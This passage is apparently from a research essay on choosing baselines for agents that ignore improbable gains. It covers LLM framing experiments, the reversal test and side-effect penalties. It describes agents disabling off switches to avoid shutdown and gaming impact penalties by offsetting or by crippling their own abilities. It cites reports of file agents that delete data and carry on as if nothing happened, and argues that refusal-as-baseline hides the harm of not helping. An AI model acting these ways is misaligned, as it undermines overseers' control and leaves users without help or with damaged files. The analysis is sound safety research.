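Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% of the time under loss wording. The gap was at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so the choice of topics can't explain it.

The cards helped most of the models, but seldom enough to make the gap small. Before nearly all of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to count a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met that standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

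It is also hard to tell why the gap shrank. Without cards, a model answered immediately, but with cards it first chose what to read, so part of the drop may come from the change in format. The contents of the cards are a bigger problem, because most of the added details count against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks late and has unknown side effects. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so anything that pushed them toward it under loss wording would shrink the gap, even if they remained just as sensitive to wording.

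One card also restates what each option keeps and another what it loses, so a model that opens both sees something close to DeKay's complete descriptions. The scenarios use incomplete descriptions ("200 people are saved for certain"), and we can't tell how much of the original gap would have remained if they had described both options completely from the start.

The format stays the same when the number of cards goes from two to four. With that increase, the gap fell further in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini, so more reading evidently doesn't reliably reduce it.

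For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak topic, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points. Perhaps the models recognized a famous textbook problem or were affected by the mention of deaths. The researchers tested neither explanation. Paraphrases that kept every number and the gain or loss wording also changed the no-card gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. A test with one vignette could therefore make the same model look steady or erratic, depending on the wording.

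Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. But the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

### Do reasoning models resist the wording?

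Those six models answered directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, do better. They gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models, which fell into two distinct groups. The reasoning models, among them GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. They hardly reacted to the order of the options or whether the options involved gains or losses. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to both. After comparing related open models, the researchers concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was probably the main cause of the difference.

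Their loss version, however, changes the outcomes and not just the wording. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure $3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $3,500. An agent that maximizes expected payoff should take the gamble in the first case, because $4,000 is more than $3,500, and the sure loss in the second. Ge and colleagues therefore counted a model as consistent if its choices flipped. Their result shows that reasoning models treat gains and losses symmetrically, which is relevant to whether an agent is asymmetric, but it doesn't show that the models ignore wording.

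Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept the facts fixed in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal step. One version of each scenario gives the chance of success, say 60%, and another gives the 40% chance of failure. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when given the chance of success but advised against the action when given the chance of failure.

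GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their answers in 33% of cases, although Gemini had been one of the steady reasoning models in the other experiment. This is probably because the two experiments asked different kinds of questions. Ge and colleagues' gambles have different expected payoffs, so a model that calculates them gets an answer that wording can't easily change. Whether to accept a treatment with a 60% chance of success depends on how much the patient minds the side effects, which arithmetic can't determine.

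The loss wording made Chandramouli and Gernand's models gamble more, but it made the models that gave advice more cautious about acting. Someone using wording to steer a model would therefore have to know whether the model is treating the question as a gamble or as a request for advice.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, is more doubtful about reasoning as a remedy. He gave five models a choice of three options with equal expected value, and found no systematic difference between those that reasoned first and those that didn't. The topic mattered much more. In a championship game, the models took the safest option 89% of the time in the gain version and the riskiest 86% of the time in the loss version. In a story about changing careers, they were instead more cautious in the loss version. In one about a business merger, they chose similarly in both versions.

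The dramatic sports result may not come from wording alone, because the team's position differs between the two versions. In the gain version the game is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A sensible coach would take more risks when behind, since losing by 17 is no worse than losing by 15. Payne's border dispute is a fairer test because both versions concern the same occupied territory. The models chose to negotiate 68% of the time when the text described an opportunity and 25% when it described a threat.

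When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, the effect vanished. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reported indifference between the options in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. This is not very surprising, because o3's published answers value a change by its size alone, which makes the three options equal by construction. Still, it fits with what Zhang and colleagues found when they tried to reduce the effect of wording. Giving the probabilities of both success and failure cut the rate of changed answers from 34% to 7%, about the rate when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the model to ignore the wording cut it only to 23%. For a designer, the lesson is to list every outcome with its probability before the model chooses, and not to rely on an instruction to ignore the wording.

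Differences in wording other than gain and loss also matter. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting dilemma in two logically equivalent wordings. The share of answers choosing the cooperative option was 4% with one wording and 69% with the other.

### Chances too large to discount

The smallest probability in these gain and loss experiments was 10%, far above one in a million. If t is 1/10,000, an agent with an asymmetric rule would not ignore any outcome in these problems, so it would rank the options by expected utility whatever the wording. The experiments would therefore not reveal that it reverses its decision on the stranger's offer when the baseline moves.

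Extrapolating to tiny probabilities is also unsafe, because the trends found in people and in language models differ, and neither provides much evidence about that range. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, report evidence of an inverted-U pattern in people, which suggests that the framing effect weakens toward very low and very high probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that their models' ratings of risk differed more between wordings as the chance of success fell from 80% to 20%.

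No experimenter has given a model an asymmetric rule, one that treats improbable gains and losses differently. A long-shot version of the disease problem would make a good test. A billion people would be at risk, and the model would choose between a program that saves 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all. The experimenter would tell it to ignore improbable gains but count every loss. If it measures from everyone dying, it should ignore the long shot and save the 200. If it measures from nobody dying, it should take the long shot, which has 800 fewer expected deaths. Describing the outcomes as lives saved in one version and as deaths in another would show whether the model takes its baseline from the wording or finds one some other way.

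A model that gives the same answer under both wordings might still not have a defensible baseline. A model that always picks the safe option has no framing gap, and GPT-4.1 with four cards came close, choosing that option 100% of the time under one wording and 96% under the other. A model that always maximizes expected payoff is also consistent, but it would pay the stranger however he phrased his offer. An asymmetric agent that always uses not paying as its baseline would consistently leave the hazard in place.

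## The present situation and doing nothing as baselines

Two natural baselines are the world as it is now and the world as it will be if the agent does nothing. People call both "the status quo", but the difference matters when something is about to change without the agent's involvement.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a case in which keeping the present situation and doing nothing lead to different outcomes. A chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to make up for it. The therapy preserves the status quo if that means people's present intelligence, but disturbs it if that means what happens without intervention. Many years after people receive the therapy, the chemical is about to vanish. Keeping people at their present level would then require poisoning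 the water, while doing nothing would make them cleverer.

The same ambiguity affects the four test cases, in each of which paying 10 has the higher expected utility. With t at 1/10,000, an asymmetric agent chooses as follows:

| Case | Baseline: the present situation | Baseline: doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hazard | Pays | Refuses |
| Long-shot rescue | Pays | Refuses |
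| Revocable ticket | Pays if the ticket counts as already held | Refuses |

In the middle column, the present counts as an uneventful day with a utility of 0. In the right-hand column, preventing a disaster is an improbable gain, so the agent ignores it.

The middle column looks close to what a careful designer would want, but its results depend on what counts as part of the present. The agent pays to keep the ticket only if the baseline includes its one-in-a-million chance of winning. A reactor's one-in-a-million chance of melting down is just as much a part of the present. If the baseline includes both chances, the agent keeps the ticket but doesn't fix the reactor. If it includes neither, the agent fixes the reactor but gives up the ticket. To keep the ticket and fix the reactor, the agent needs a baseline that includes good prospects and leaves out bad ones, and someone would have to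 justify describing the present that way.

The agent still lets the ticket go if the baseline counts it at its expected value of 1,000. Letting it go is then a loss of 1,000, while paying almost certainly leaves the agent 1,010 below the baseline, and the agent ignores the improbable prize.

### Causing a disaster and allowing one

An agent that measures from doing nothing still guards against some disasters. Suppose it could gain 10 by starting a machine that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth 1 billion. Starting the machine scores about 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent leaves it off, and would do the same for any benefit up to almost 1,000. Now suppose the machine is already running and the agent would lose 10 by switching it off. The agent leaves it on, and would do so however small the loss, because the risk of disaster is now part of the baseline.

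Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone could argue on those grounds that this isn't a defect in the agent. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher who posts as Vika, takes a similar view of what counts as an AI system's impact. In the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), she writes that if nobody deploys an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't the agent's responsibility. A reader had objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from doing nothing when nobody dies. Krakovna suspected that this feeling came partly from the word "killing", and asked whether the question would persist without it.

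Another reason to hold this view is practical, since an agent that constantly looked for improbable disasters to prevent would be intrusive, and perhaps dangerous if its estimates were poor.

But people who distinguish causing from allowing rarely think that allowing a disaster doesn't matter at all, and they don't usually think the distinction depends on a probability threshold. The agent will pay up to 200,000 to remove the hazard if its probability is 1 in 5,000, but nothing if its probability is 1 in 20,000, although the expected loss is still 50,000. Only a very strange moral view about allowing harm would fit that pattern.

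Whether inaction is a suitable baseline also depends on the agent's job. A writing assistant may reasonably ignore a distant reactor, but an agent whose job is to watch the reactor isn't a bystander. The inaction baseline is clearly wrong for the monitoring agent, and theories of harm that deal with duties and entitlements are meant to explain why. It is more defensible for the writing assistant, though probably as a way to stop the assistant meddling and not as an account of what matters.

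### The reversal test

A different problem with using the present as the baseline is that people tend to favour it for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

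The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we ask whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present value is better than those nearby. Few values are likely to be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but wouldn't want to lower it either.

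Someone can pass the test by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. The United States, for example, might reasonably keep its units of measurement because of the cost of switching, even if the metric system is better. Risk can also be a good reason, but Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty supports the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. An asymmetric agent can't rely on that reason, because it removes improbable gains before comparing them with the losses. For the same reason, it won't swap one lottery ticket for an equally good one.

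Bostrom and Ord use the story about the chemical for a stronger version, the double reversal test. Surely people should take the gene therapy when the chemical arrives and shouldn't poison the water when it leaves. They then end up with enhanced intelligence, just as if they had taken the therapy with no chemical in the water. If that result is good, it is hard to see why enhancement would be bad.

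Measuring from the present leads an asymmetric agent into this inconsistency. Suppose it holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1 billion. A thief is about to take the ticket, and for 10 the agent can buy a duplicate with the same number. It buys the duplicate because it counts being left without a ticket as an improbable loss. The thief then returns the original, so the agent has two tickets and is 10 poorer. Without the thief, the agent could have reached the same position by buying the duplicate for 10, but it would have refused because it would have counted the second prize as an improbable gain.

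An agent that measures gains and losses against doing nothing refuses the duplicate whether or not there is a thief. This is more consistent, but in Bostrom and Ord's story it corresponds to turning down the therapy while the chemical damages everyone's brain.

#### A defence of existing things

Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to regret what happened, because children aren't interchangeable. If Cohen is right, losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one.

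This is a reason to measure from the present, and it can support treating the hazard differently from the promise, because a hazard might threaten a particular forest or person while a promise might offer only new ones. The principle doesn't help with the revocable ticket, since nobody has reason to cherish a lottery ticket for its own sake.

The reason to preserve existing things doesn't justify the size of the asymmetry either. Nebel says that this reason isn't absolute and only partly supports the opponents of enhancement. An agent that gave existing things five times their normal weight would still give up something worth 10 for a promise with an expected value of 1,000. To refuse, it would have to ignore the promise altogether, and a fondness for existing things doesn't justify that.

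Nebel also accepts that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, a customer could have cared about keeping the same brand or the same taste. He suggests that if leaving things alone would destroy something valuable, we might describe preventing its destruction as the status quo. That favours the present over inaction as a baseline, but it also makes the baseline depend heavily on how someone describes the status quo.

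In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in another way, which Bostrom and Ord overlooked. He also thinks the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers came to the choice between these baselines through a practical problem. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't mention vases. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone. One solution is to subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

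total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β controls how much the penalty matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a suitable β makes a robot walk around a vase, which takes only a little longer, but still lets it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

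The penalty needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in 2017, defined inaction by supposing that nobody ever turned the AI system on. Later researchers compared three options:

| Baseline | What the current state is compared with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began |
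| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

The starting state is the present situation, frozen at the moment of deployment. The other two are versions of doing nothing.

#### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt. On their scale, 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the undesired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With a starting-state baseline, the two more sensitive penalties lowered the score to 0. The agent knocked the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. With either inaction baseline, the agent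 did not interfere, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

This problem is called interference. An asymmetric agent with sensible utilities wouldn't take the sushi, because it would recognize a fed customer as a good outcome. It can still interfere when a change is uncertain. Suppose a natural process has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1 billion and an equal chance of producing a gain of 2 billion, and the agent can stop it at a loss of 10. If the agent measures from the present, it ignores the possible gain, counts an expected loss of 1,000 and stops the process. If it measures from doing nothing, it counts the forfeited gain as an expected loss of 2,000 and leaves the process alone.

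Interference is closely related to the behaviour a designer wants in the hazard case, since in both the agent prevents a change it didn't cause. Measuring from inaction discourages both. This is acceptable in a side-effect penalty because the agent also has a task reward, which the designer can use to reward putting out fires. Krakovna explains in her comments that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. The baseline matters much more in asymmetric discounting, where it determines which consequences the agent counts at all.

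#### Offsetting

The initial inaction baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of the simulated worlds, a vase moves along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

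*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. Once the agent has saved the vase, the next comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back in danger. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, none of the penalties with this baseline led to offsetting.

Turner and colleagues also explain what each baseline assumes. Measuring from the starting state assumes that this state was good. Initial inaction assumes that the processes already under way would lead to a good state, and stepwise inaction assumes that those processes, including people, keep adjusting to what the agent does. None of these assumptions holds in every case. A hospital patient may start in a terrible state and may get worse without treatment.

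An asymmetric agent that uses initial inaction as its baseline doesn't put the vase back, but it can protect something it rescued while leaving something equally valuable exposed to the same risk. Suppose it saves a painting worth 1 billion from a fire that would certainly have destroyed it. Later there is a one-in-a-million risk of theft, which a guard costing 10 would prevent. The baseline is a world without the painting, so having it counts as a nearly certain gain. The guard raises the chance of keeping it from 0.999999 to 1, which is worth 1,000, so the agent hires the guard. If an equally valuable painting was never in a fire, the baseline includes the painting and the small chance of theft. Preventing the theft is then an improbable gain, so the agent doesn't hire a guard.

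### Delayed effects

Resetting the baseline at every step can miss harm that takes time to occur. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing in that step. Researchers therefore use inaction rollouts, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given point on. They compare a rollout that begins after the action with one that begins as if the agent hadn't acted.

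Turner and colleagues calculate how much difference this can make for an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Their penalty measures how an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. In this example, staying on for one step counts as 1 and, with their discount factor, staying on forever counts as 250. The simple version of the penalty is only 1 for disabling the switch at the first step, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is much larger when the comparison is with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, because that rollout ends in shutdown.

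Rollouts don't solve every problem. In Vika's example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop. Once open, the door stays open by default, so the baseline now includes the open door and any strangers who may walk in. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door behind it.

In her other, more alarming example, an agent is driving along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. It accelerates, and from then on the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian unless the agent brakes. With a rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so braking earns no credit and probably brings a further penalty. Initial inaction handles this case properly, because the car would never have moved if the agent had done nothing from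 the start.

So undoing an action is desirable at the red light but undesirable for the rescued vase. Krakovna prefers to return to the initial inaction baseline and improve the task reward. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off the belt, has a reason to keep the vase safe. Where this isn't practical, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

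### An agent that would tie its own hands

Asymmetric discounting makes the red-light problem worse. Suppose running a boiler is worth 2,000 and creates a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that costs 1 billion. After starting it, the agent can close a valve for 10 and remove the risk. An agent with a stepwise baseline compares its options at each step as follows:

| When it chooses | Option | Score |
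|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Leave the boiler off | 0 |
| Before starting | Start it and never close the valve | about 1,000 |
| Before starting | Start it and close the valve | 1,990 |
| After starting | Leave the valve open | 0 |
| After starting | Close the valve | about −10 |

Before starting the boiler, the agent can see that closing the valve is the better plan. Once the boiler is on, the possible explosion is part of the baseline and preventing it is an improbable gain, so the agent leaves the valve open. If it foresees this, it will pay nearly 990 for a device that closes the valve automatically. The agent itself would cause the explosion, so even someone who distinguishes causing harm from allowing it can't excuse the agent's behaviour on those grounds. An agent that uses initial inaction as its baseline closes the valve, because it still compares everything with a world in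 which the boiler was never on.

In a reply to Vika, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time in a similar sense: an agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. His argument works through the attainable utility penalty of Turner and colleagues. For each of several auxiliary goals, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

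penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The goals can be random, because an action like breaking expensive equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve. In one experiment, five random goals were enough.

Suppose a robot's task is to reach a blue button, and it has a single auxiliary goal of reaching a red one. Each step that changes its distance from the red button incurs a penalty. If the robot could temporarily disable its ability to move toward the red button, its steps would have less effect on how soon it could get there, and it could walk to the blue button with almost no penalty. Its task does not require visiting the red button, so it would disable the ability only to change what the penalty measures.

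The robot's trick also works with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. It works because the penalty depends on what the agent could do, so changing the baseline doesn't prevent the trick. The problem in the boiler example, however, depends on resetting the baseline, so switching to initial inaction fixes it.

### Penalizing only what gets worse

These penalties also differ in whether they treat gains and losses alike. Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called relative reachability. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. The distance from a baseline state s′ to the current state sₜ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

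d(sₜ; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty rises, and it rises more for a hundred vases than for one. The "max" means that only losses count. The penalty doesn't change if the agent becomes able to reach more states than it could from the baseline. Turner and colleagues' penalty uses absolute values, so it counts both gains and losses.

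Turner and colleagues have a good reason to penalize an agent for becoming more capable. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch can do more than it could from the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same thing when they tested the initial inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But a penalty on all change can also get in the way of improvements that people want.

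These experiments didn't involve tiny probabilities, so they don't test asymmetric discounting directly, but they show that using inaction as the baseline doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. Its behavior also depends on how the designer treats increases and decreases relative to the baseline.

### What "nothing" means halfway through a task

Researchers still use inaction baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version, on the grounds that it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly and never penalizes inaction.

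In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge a whole deployment against inaction. Their baseline is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent, and any performance below it is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. This is roughly what would be left without the benefits of human effort. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline toward this lower point, the more catastrophic they judge it to be.

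Probably the best justification for an inaction baseline is that a developer deciding whether to release an agent is choosing between having the agent and not having it. The developer's baseline value also includes improbable events at full weight, so an agent that prevents rare disasters gets credit for doing so. But this justification applies to the developer's decision, and it doesn't follow that the agent should compare each of its own actions with doing nothing.

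Once the agent is at work, it may be unclear what counts as doing nothing. A robot on a grid can stand still, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver on a winding road can't, because a car that nobody steers will crash. If that crash were the baseline, the agent would have no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car.

A language-model agent can easily be in the driver's position. Suppose a user asks one to move customer records to a new database. It has copied half of them, deleting the old copies as it goes, when it notices a possible fault. "Doing nothing" could mean any of these:

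| Meaning | What happens to the records |
|---|---|
| Issuing no more commands | They stay split between two databases |
| Handing the task back with an explanation | They stay split until someone reads the message |
| Returning to where the task began | The agent has to carry out many more commands to restore them |
| Never having started | They would all still be in the old database |

Suppose leaving the records split carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 billion, and the agent can finish the job safely with a loss of 10. If its baseline is issuing no more commands, it stops and leaves the records split, because avoiding the larger loss counts as an improbable gain. If its baseline is never having started, it finishes the job, which the user would surely prefer.

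Real file-handling accidents suggest that stopping is often not enough, since an agent that does nothing after deleting a folder hasn't returned the user to a neutral position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving AI agents and files. In 39% of them the agent deleted something, in 44% it overwrote or otherwise altered files, and in 42% there was harm outside the project it was working on. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Recovery took substantial effort in 29% of cases, and some effects, such as leaking a password, were impossible to reverse. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm.

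A designer can choose the default action explicitly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) always give their agent a cautious option, such as deferring or taking no action, and penalize departures from it. Asking the user is often a more sensible default, but learning what to avoid may not teach an agent to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training on examples of actions to avoid didn't teach any version of the model to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

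In a conversation, doing nothing means refusing a request, and using refusal as the baseline hides the harm of not helping. Suppose someone asks about a mild symptom after starting a new medicine. A reply has a 1-in-50,000 chance of saving their life and a 1-in-500,000 chance of misleading them and causing their death. With t at 1/10,000, an asymmetric agent that measures from refusing ignores the possible gain and counts the possible loss. It therefore refuses unless the reply has some more ordinary benefit, although replying is ten times as likely to save the person as to kill them. If its baseline is replying, the agent ignores the small chance that refusing would prevent a death but counts the small chance that refusing would lead to one, so it replies.

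Over a million such conversations, replying would save about 20 lives and cause about 2 deaths. A developer who sets one policy for all of them can be almost certain that replying will save someone, so the threshold no longer removes the benefit, even when refusing is the baseline.

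## Expectations and the best attainable future as baselines

An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably see it as a loss, even if it makes her richer than she was. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) uses this example to argue that people measure outcomes from what they recently expected, not from what they have. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels different from someone who never planned to go, though neither has lost a possession. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that in nearly all the experiments that had seemed to favour the status quo as the baseline, participants probably expected to keep what they had.

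An AI agent that plans ahead has expectations too, at least in the sense that it assigns probabilities to what will happen. A designer can build a baseline from these probabilities in several ways, and the resulting baselines give different answers in the test cases.

### A prospect's own value

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, measures each outcome of a prospect from the value of the prospect as a whole. Outcomes below that value are disappointing and get extra weight. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, give a formula for the value v that amounts to this:

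v = [Σ p(o) × u(o) over outcomes above v + (1 + β) × Σ p(o) × u(o) over the rest] / [1 + β × P(outcome not above v)]

The number β sets the extra weight, and β = 0 gives expected utility. Since v appears on both sides of the equation, we have to solve for it. If β is 1, a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 50/1.5 ≈ 33, because the 0 counts twice and the 100 once.

With the same β, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1 billion is worth about 500, and the same chance of losing 1 billion is worth about −2,000. This agent is cautious, but it still pays 10 for the promise. It would refuse only if β were about 99 or more, and even then the stranger could get it to pay by promising a bigger prize.

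A designer could combine Gul's baseline with a threshold, so that the agent ignores outcomes above v if their total probability is below t and weights everything else normally. With t at 1/10,000, paying for the promise is worth −10, so the agent refuses. Leaving the hazard in place is worth −1,000, so the agent pays to remove it. Rephrasing the offer makes no difference, because v depends only on the outcomes and their probabilities. However, the agent doesn't attempt the long-shot rescue, because escaping the disaster is improbable and worth far more than the rest of the prospect.

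### Comparing an outcome with what the agent expected

An agent's expectation can also be a whole prospect. *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (Sugden, 2003) allowed for this, and Schmidt and colleagues took their state-by-state comparison from its theory. Kőszegi and Rabin instead compare each outcome with every outcome the agent thought possible, not just the one in the same state, as if the actual and expected outcomes were independent. In their theory, someone who expected a gamble between $0 and $100 and gets $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100.

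The revocable ticket shows how much this matters. Suppose someone has told the agent that it will keep its free ticket, which has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1 billion. The agent now learns that keeping the ticket costs 10.

A state-by-state comparison gives −10 for paying and −1,000 for giving up the ticket, the same scores as when holding the ticket is the baseline, so the agent pays.

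The independent comparison has four parts for an agent that pays:

| What the agent gets | What it compares this with | Probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | nearly 1 | about −10 |
| −10 | 1 billion | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about −1,000 |
| 999,999,990 | 0 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | ignored as an improbable gain |
| 999,999,990 | 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | practically 0 |

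Paying therefore scores about −1,010 and giving up the ticket scores −1,000, so the agent gives it up. If the agent pays, it will almost certainly not win, and it will compare that result with the prize it might have won, just as it would without the ticket. The chance of winning should make up for this, but the agent ignores that chance. Kőszegi and Rabin's own theory has no threshold and adds a term for how good the outcome is in itself, so with any ordinary degree of loss aversion it would recommend paying.

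The next table extends the comparison to all four test cases, for an agent that expects to end up with one of its two options.

| Comparison | Promise | Hazard | Long-shot rescue | Revocable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State by state, expecting not to pay | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| State by state, expecting to pay | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Independent, expecting either | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

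With the state-by-state comparison, the agent does whatever it expected to do. An agent used to a faulty reactor leaves it alone, and one that expects to pay the stranger pays him.

Kőszegi and Rabin limit this freedom by requiring that a person expect only what she would actually do. They call a plan that meets this requirement a personal equilibrium, and both plans here meet it. They then suppose that the person picks the equilibrium she likes best. *Loss Aversion with a State-dependent Reference Point* (De Giorgi and Post, 2008) shows that when outcomes are compared state by state, someone who can choose her reference point freely ends up with the option she would have chosen without one. The same is true of an asymmetric agent that also values outcomes in themselves. Every plan scores 0 against itself, so the agent ranks the plans by ordinary expected utility alone and pays the stranger.

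The agent chooses better under the independent comparison. It refuses the promise and removes the hazard whichever option it expected. It will also swap its lottery ticket for an equally good one plus a small bonus, because it treats tickets with the same odds as equivalent. This willingness to swap is an improvement in an agent, although Schmidt and colleagues count it as a weakness in a theory of human behaviour because people resist such swaps.

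The protection against the stranger has a limit. If the agent already expects to pay, it pays if the prize multiplied by the square of its probability exceeds the price. For a one-in-a-million chance and a price of 10, the prize has to exceed 10 trillion. That is 10,000 times the original promise, but the stranger can raise the promise without spending anything.

It is also hard to say why an agent should make the independent comparison at all. In an example adapted from De Giorgi and Post, you expect a coin flip that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Someone offers you another bet on the same flip, which pays nothing on heads and 101 on tails. The new bet is better under the independent comparison because its best payoff is slightly higher, although you would feel the loss of 100 if the coin landed heads. De Giorgi and Post also consider an investor who judges her results against a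 market index. If she copies the index exactly, she can never do worse than it, but the independent comparison still includes losses. An agent that gives improbable losses full weight could make large sacrifices to avoid these impossible losses.

### Turning down a free ticket

People get used to a choice once they have made it, and in later work Kőszegi and Rabin described this by letting each option serve as its own reference point. An asymmetric agent built this way turns down a free ticket. It compares the ticket's outcomes with one another and finds about a one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing when it might have won 1 billion, which scores −1,000. It discounts the reverse case, winning when it might have got nothing, because that is an improbable gain. Having no ticket scores 0, so the agent prefers that.

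Any certain outcome scores 0 when measured against itself, even a certain loss of a million. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) note in *Searching for the Reference Point* that without consumption utility, the value of an outcome in itself, Kőszegi and Rabin's later model would imply that people are indifferent between a certain $1 and a certain $1,000.

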